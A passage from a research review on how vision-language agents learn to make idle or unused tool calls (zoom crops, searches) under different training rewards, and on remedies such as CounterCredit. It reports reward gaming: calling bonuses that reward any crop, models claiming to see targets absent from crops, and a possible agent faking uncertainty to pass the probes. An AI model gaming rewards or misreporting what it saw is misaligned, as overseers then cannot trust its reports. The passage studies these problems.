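- Oₜ₊₁ = g(Wₜ₊₁, Tₜ₊₁): the next return depends on the changed world.

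Suppose an agent fixes a line of code and then runs a test, which passes. If a researcher deletes the edit from the trace but keeps the rest, the trace still shows a passing test. The model may then give the right answer because of that test result, making the edit look unnecessary. Replacing the edit's output can also be misleading. The output may only confirm that the file was saved, so replacing it changes nothing, even though the task depended on the edit.

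The remedy is to restore the environment to its state before the call, omit the call, and rerun everything after it. This measures the call's total effect, including whatever the agent does instead. It works for files in a sandbox if the saved copy is complete, but a sent email can't be undone, so testing such calls requires a simulated environment. Iskandar and Gamez removed only tools that read information because they suspected that an agent without a code-editing tool couldn't finish its tasks.

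Even a search can change what later searches return. The software in *Bridge Evidence* never shows the agent the same document twice, so if a researcher removes the first search, its documents can turn up in the second. The second search will then look more useful than it was in the original run.

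## Why do agents learn calls they do not use, and can training stop it?

The leading hypothesis is that training rewards useful and idle calls equally. Experiments have tested only parts of it so far.

Suppose an agent attempts the number plate question eight times and zooms in during four of them. If all eight answers are right, an outcome-only reward gives every attempt the same score. No attempt beats the group's average, so training neither encourages nor discourages the zoom. If some attempts fail, training strengthens the correct ones, including any that zoomed in on a shop window, so an idle call can persist as long as it doesn't make the answer wrong.

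A bonus for calling goes further. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, write the reward behind DeepEyes as

R = correct + λ · correct · called

where "correct" and "called" are each 1 or 0 and λ is the size of the bonus. If λ is 0.5, a correct answer earns 1.5 with a call and 1 without one. In the group of eight correct attempts, the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the four attempts with a call get a weight of +1 and the other four get −1. The weights would be the same if λ were 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. The crop of the shop window earns the bonus too.

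Liu and colleagues, who replaced crops in finished traces, blame this kind of bonus. It rewards an agent for including a crop, whatever the crop shows, so the agent can add any crop and then answer from its written reasoning.

Yu Zhao and colleagues blame the training questions. They repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model along the way. Its accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Over the same period, the rate at which it claimed to see the target in crops that didn't contain it rose from 52% to 100%. They think that as the model learns to answer more questions from the full photograph, it has less need to read the crop. But because they repeated DeepEyes's own training, this run can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the reward.

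A proper test would train several copies of one model on the same questions and vary only the reward. One copy would be rewarded only for correct answers, another would also get a bonus for each call, and a third would get the bonus only for calls that were needed and used. Researchers would swap the crops at regular intervals to see whether the agent still depended on them, and repeat each run with several random seeds. They would then repeat the experiment on questions that nobody can answer from a first look at the image. On those questions, an agent that ignores its crops will rarely answer correctly, so even a reward for correct answers alone should teach it to use them.

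Peng and colleagues ran part of this test. Before any reinforcement learning, when their model had only copied example traces, 88.2% of its calls on V* failed the test for need, the test for use, or both. Outcome-only training lowered this to 82.1%. In this case, the model learned the idle calls by imitation rather than from the reward, and most of them remained after reinforcement learning.

### When tool use dies out

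An agent trained on outcomes alone can also stop calling tools. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* applied the same reinforcement learning to the model already trained with real images and the one already trained with placeholders. The real-image model stopped calling tools by step 300 and was still making no calls at step 800. The placeholder model nearly stopped around step 200, but recovered and settled at an average call rate of 75%.

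The placeholder model could not have used its surviving calls, since they never returned a picture, and the calls didn't clearly help in any other way. The model's average on the six main test sets fell from 71.2% before reinforcement learning to 69.3% after it, with a large loss on questions about depth and distance. These results come from a single pair of runs. Shao and colleagues also note that DeepEyesV2 kept tool use stable by starting from a larger set of examples.

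Kim and colleagues saw a similar collapse on questions about the three-dimensional layout of a scene, such as which of two objects is higher. They started every run from Mini-o3, which scored 54.5% on their test of 5,250 questions. They then trained the model on 1,200 other questions.

| Training | Runs with a call, start → end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 20% → 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned | 0% → 0% | 58.1% |
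| Bonus for calling | 20% → 100% | 59.9% |
| Outcome-only, with pressure for variety | 20% → 3% | 62.9% |
| Tool banned, with pressure for variety | 0% → 0% | 57.8% |

The pressure for variety is a bonus term in training that keeps the model's choice of words from becoming too predictable. With the bonus, the agent went from calling a tool in about a fifth of its runs to calling one in all of them, yet accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with outcome-only training. Partway through training, the agent with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the outcome-only agent, but its crops overlapped one another just as much, so it was mostly looking at the same places again.

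Kim and colleagues conclude that tools are a temporary support that helps the model learn during training, even if it later stops using them. The 1.1-point advantage of outcome-only training over a ban is weak evidence for this, because two training runs can differ that much by chance. The 5.1-point gap between the two runs with pressure for variety is better evidence, because those runs differed only in access to the tool.

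It is less clear why the calls disappear. Kim and colleagues suspect that training favours answering directly because it is shorter and has fewer steps that can go wrong. They had excluded runs that exceeded the call limit so that long runs wouldn't count as failures, but tool use still collapsed. When calls hardly affect accuracy, an outcome-only reward does little to keep the call rate stable, and habits copied from examples or small advantages of shorter answers can shift it in either direction. An agent that never zooms makes no performative calls, but it can't read a plate that is illegible in the initial view.

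### What the remedies reward

Researchers have tried to teach better tool use by changing the reward or the training questions. Each remedy checks something different, and each can let some idle calls through:

| What training favours | An idle call it can miss |
|---|---|
| Small crops from which another model can answer | A sharp crop of a plate the agent had already read |
| Crops that a judge finds relevant | A good crop that the agent ignores |
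| Calls that turn a wrong answer into a right one | A call that would have helped with any picture |
| Steps on a list of necessary evidence | A step whose result the agent already knew from its first look |
| Calls on whose return the next text depends | A crop that the agent describes but doesn't need |
| Questions on which the right crop helps | An unnecessary extra call before a correct answer |

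Liu and colleagues use the first approach. The agent earns a reward if another model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and a second reward for keeping the crops small. Without the second reward, an agent could return most of the photograph. They report that training with these rewards substantially improved their faithfulness scores, but the reward for sufficient crops uses the same formula as their sufficiency score, so some improvement on that score is to be expected.

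CodeV's developers rewarded crops that a judge found relevant. This reward can teach an agent where to zoom without teaching it to read the resulting crop. When Yu Zhao and colleagues left CodeV's own first crops in place, CodeV still denied seeing the target in 84.1% of the crops that showed it.

TACO, another training method from 2026, compares the model's answers with and without the call and gives credit when the call turns a wrong answer into a right one. Peng and colleagues applied this rule to calls they had already tested. It credited only 5% to 7% of the calls, but 42% to 50% of those were both needed and used, a much higher share than judges achieved. Because TACO removes the whole call, it doesn't show whether the picture mattered. On V*, 19.4% of the credited calls were needed but not used.

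Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, reward progress through a list of necessary steps. A stronger model writes the list before the main training begins. For the question about when the van's company was founded, the list might have two steps: crop the van to read the name, then search for the founding year. With N steps on the list, the reward for the process is

(1/N) · [(1 − a) · facts found + a · goals pursued − a · off-list calls − b · repeated calls]

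where a and b are weights. Suppose both are 0.5. An agent that completes the two steps with one call each earns (1/2) · (1 + 1) = 1. If it also crops the name a second time, it earns 0.75. A separate model judges whether the agent pursued each goal and wrote down each fact.

With the full reward, Long and colleagues' agent made 1.55 calls per question and averaged 69.7% over seven test sets. An agent trained only on correct answers averaged 69.6% with 3.11 calls, but it had fewer training questions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference in calls. When Long and colleagues rewarded only the pursuit of goals, the agent made 5.36 calls per question, and its accuracy on search questions was 34.6%, compared with 59.4% for the full reward. It had learned to ask for the right things but not to use the results.

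This method works for web searches as well as crops. An agent trained only on search questions improved from 75.0% to 82.3% on three visual test sets when Long and colleagues gave it a zoom tool it hadn't used in training, and it made fewer calls in total.

### Charging for idle calls

Adding a small penalty for calls is simpler than writing a list of steps, but the penalty has to apply to the right calls. Yilin Zhao and colleagues use Visual Feedback Dependency, their measure of how much the agent's next text depends on the returned crop. They score one randomly chosen call from each run and, if the score is low, count all the scorable calls in that run as low-dependency. This estimate is noisy but saves computation. They add a penalty for every call on questions the model could already answer reliably without a tool.

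The cost matters only among correct attempts, so a cheap wrong answer gains nothing. Each correct attempt receives an extra weight proportional to

(average cost of the correct attempts − its own cost) / maximum number of calls

If three correct attempts use 0, 1 and 2 calls and the maximum is four, this gives +0.25, 0 and −0.25. Trained with these weights, Qwen3-VL-8B made 0.99 calls per question, 12% fewer than the 1.13 it made after outcome-only training. Average accuracy was almost the same (68.1% and 68.0%).

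The average combines gains and losses. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on VisualProbe but fell by 3.1 on V* and 2.6 on the 8K version of HR-Bench. The largest gain, from 47.6% to 61.5%, was on questions where the tool had originally done harm. The percentages are consistent with 166 questions, or about 23 more correct answers.

Yilin Zhao and colleagues also tried treating every call as redundant. This cut calls by about half, but accuracy fell from 77.2% to 70.7% on the questions where the tool had originally helped. When they instead applied the per-call penalty to all questions, the agent was less accurate and made more calls than the one trained with their method.

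In *ZoomLynx*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem. They first trained a model on more than 237,000 examples of answering directly, zooming, recovering from a bad crop and giving up when the evidence was missing. For the recovery examples, they kept the model's own failed crop and had a stronger model continue from there. This stage reduced calls on easy questions and increased them on questions that needed a closer look. Further training with a penalty for each call removed some calls, but the agent also missed more of the zooms it needed and gave up less often on unanswerable questions.

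### Choosing questions that need a look

Harder questions should help if easy ones teach agents to ignore their crops. Yu Zhao and colleagues wrote roughly 13,000 questions, mostly about small objects, and marked the region containing the evidence for each. During training, the current model answered each question from the full photograph alone and again with the correct crop added. They kept a question only if the crop raised accuracy by a set amount, so a question dropped out once the model had learned to answer it without the crop. They also rewarded correct direct answers to questions the model could reliably answer without a tool.

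At the start of training, having the tool lowered accuracy on the 8K version of HR-Bench from 68.8% to 62.4%. By the end, having the tool raised accuracy from 71.5% to 77.3%. With the reward for direct answers but no question selection, tool use fell below 1% by step 24 and final accuracy was only 71.5%. So selecting questions helped preserve useful calls.

It is less clear that selection taught the agent to read its crops. The full method correctly recognised whether the target was in a substituted crop 94.5% of the time. Without selection or the reward for direct answers, the figure was still 91.9%. The biggest change came from leaving out a short first stage in which the model copied 1,000 worked examples. The agent then claimed to see the target in 96.3% of crops that didn't contain it. Suitable questions were meant to prevent this, but they weren't enough on their own.

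### Rewarding only needed and used calls

CounterCredit, the method that Peng and colleagues propose, builds the tests for need and use into the reward. Each call's credit q is the smaller of its decision value D and its evidence value E. A call passes if q is above a threshold ε and the final answer is correct. The reward for a run is

R = r + min(C, γ · Σ(q − ε)) − ρ · (number of calls that don't pass)

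where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the calls that pass. Peng and colleagues set γ = 0.5, ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.05, cap the total bonus at C = 0.7, and allow at most six calls.

The zoom on the shopping cart had D = 0.56 and E = 0.48, so q = 0.48 and the bonus is 0.5 × (0.48 − 0.05) = 0.215. Four possible runs would score as follows:

| Run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, with only the useful zoom | 1.215 |
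| Correct, with the useful zoom and two idle ones | 1.115 |
| Correct, with no calls | 1.00 |
| Wrong, with three calls | −0.15 |

A correct run always scores higher than a wrong one. In the worst case, a correct run has six failing calls and scores 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.70. A wrong run can't get a bonus, so it never scores above zero. This guarantee depends on the call limit and, with the same penalty per call, would not hold if the limit were 20.

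Peng and colleagues also changed how training compares attempts. In a group of correct attempts with only idle calls, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the size of the penalty, just as it cancels the size of a bonus for calling. They therefore divide only the outcome term and leave the penalties and bonuses on their original scale. When they normalized everything together, accuracy on V* fell to 62.8%, below the starting model's, though that run also differed in another detail of the calculation.

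The runs in the main experiment used the same starting model and the same 16,000 questions, and differed only in the reward. The last column shows the share of calls on V* that failed at least one test.

| Training | Accuracy on V* | Average over seven test sets | Calls per question on V* | Calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.7% | 65.0% | 2.68 | 88.2% |
| Outcome-only | 80.1% | 68.9% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
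| Reward in the style of TACO | 85.1% | 71.6% | 2.45 | 62.9% |
| Test for use only | 82.2% | 69.4% | 1.46 | 71.3% |
| Test for need only | 84.3% | 71.3% | 1.65 | 65.0% |
| Both tests, charge but no bonus | 81.2% | 70.0% | 1.35 | 62.2% |
| Both tests, bonus but no charge | 85.9% | 73.1% | 2.70 | 48.7% |
| CounterCredit | 89.5% | 76.1% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

Outcome-only training and CounterCredit produced almost the same number of calls, but many more of CounterCredit's calls passed. Multiplying the last two columns gives about 0.33 passing calls per question for outcome-only training, hardly more than the starting model's 0.32, and 1.22 for CounterCredit. CounterCredit did worse with only one of its two tests, and also with only the charge or only the bonus. The agent made fewer calls without the bonus and many more without the charge.

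Three CounterCredit runs with different random seeds scored between 88.5% and 90.1% on V*, so the 9.4-point lead over outcome-only training is unlikely to be luck. However, the other rewards were each tested in only one run.

These results support the idea that idle calls persist because an outcome-only reward doesn't discourage them. Mini-o3 complicates this explanation because it was also trained with an outcome-only reward, yet the released model scored 87.4% on V* and only 40.7% of its calls there failed. This kind of reward can evidently produce a much better agent than the one in the table, though Mini-o3's training also differed from that of Peng and colleagues' outcome-only model in other ways, including the starting model and call limit.

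### Small targets gain most

If CounterCredit teaches agents to look in useful ways, it should help most when the target is hard to see. Peng and colleagues divided the V* questions into three nearly equal groups by how much of the photograph the target fills.

| Target's share of the photograph | Starting model | Outcome-only | CounterCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.031% | 65.1% | 66.7% | 82.5% |
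| 0.031% to 0.110% | 70.3% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Over 0.110% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 93.8% |

In an average-sized V* photograph, 0.031% of the area is about 33 by 33 pixels, little more than one visual token even before the image is shrunk. On these smallest targets, outcome-only training added one correct answer to the starting model's total, and CounterCredit added eleven. CounterCredit also used slightly fewer calls than outcome-only training (2.19 per question compared with 2.38).

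CounterCredit's lead over outcome-only training didn't shrink steadily as targets got larger. It was 15.8 points for the smallest targets, 3.1 for the middle group and 9.4 for the largest. With about 64 questions in each group, the last two leads amount to two and six questions. Even so, the clear gain on the smallest targets is what we would expect if the agent had learned to fetch detail it couldn't see at first.

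### When the reward is also the metric

CounterCredit trains the agent to pass the same two tests used to measure its failure rate. The fall in that rate from 82.1% to 31.4% therefore shows that the agent learned to pass the tests more often, but it could overstate how much the agent's behaviour improved.

An agent might even learn to game the tests. If it wrote doubtful reasoning before a call, its score for answering immediately would fall, and the crop would seem to help more. Peng and colleagues leave open whether longer training would make an agent adapt to the probe.

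For a separate check, they stopped each run on V* at its first call and counted correct answers, without using the threshold or the reward formula:

| Training | No call | Random patch | Real crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.4% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| Outcome-only | 77.5% | 74.7% | 76.4% |
| CounterCredit | 78.5% | 74.3% | 85.3% |

When the three models answered at once, before receiving the crop, their accuracies were within about 3 points of one another. CounterCredit's model was the most accurate, so there is no sign that it had learned to fake uncertainty. The real crop then helped that model far more than the other two. On the 4K version of HR-Bench, it added 4.3 points to the accuracy of CounterCredit's model and changed the others' by only 0.3 points.

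This is good evidence of a real change, though the check still uses the same kinds of intervention as the reward. Peng and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Terra, which had no part in the training, score the same calls on V*. CounterCredit had the smallest share of calls in which the real crop did no better than random patches. The researchers acknowledge that an evaluation designed independently of the reward would be more convincing.

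### Does better tool use raise accuracy?

Making fewer idle calls doesn't by itself make an agent more accurate. The experiments by Yilin Zhao's group and by Long and colleagues mainly reduced the number of calls and left average accuracy almost unchanged. We would expect this if most of the removed calls had no effect on the answer.

The share of calls that pass the tests also predicts accuracy poorly. Four of Peng and colleagues' training runs had failure rates between 62% and 65% on V*, yet their accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 85.1%. An agent can have a good share of useful calls because it makes few calls, and still fail to zoom when it should.

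An agent can also score well without reading its crops faithfully. The model that Yu Zhao and colleagues trained without the 1,000 worked examples claimed to see almost every missing target, but still scored 88.0% on V*, compared with 90.1% for their full method. The gap was larger on HR-Bench 8K (73.3% compared with 77.3%) and larger still on HaloQuest, a test that includes questions with false premises (34.2% compared with 70.7%).

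Accuracy should rise when training adds useful calls on questions that the agent would otherwise get wrong. CounterCredit's results on the smallest targets fit this. Most questions on a test like V* need no zoom, so an agent can learn to use its tool much better and gain only a few points of accuracy.
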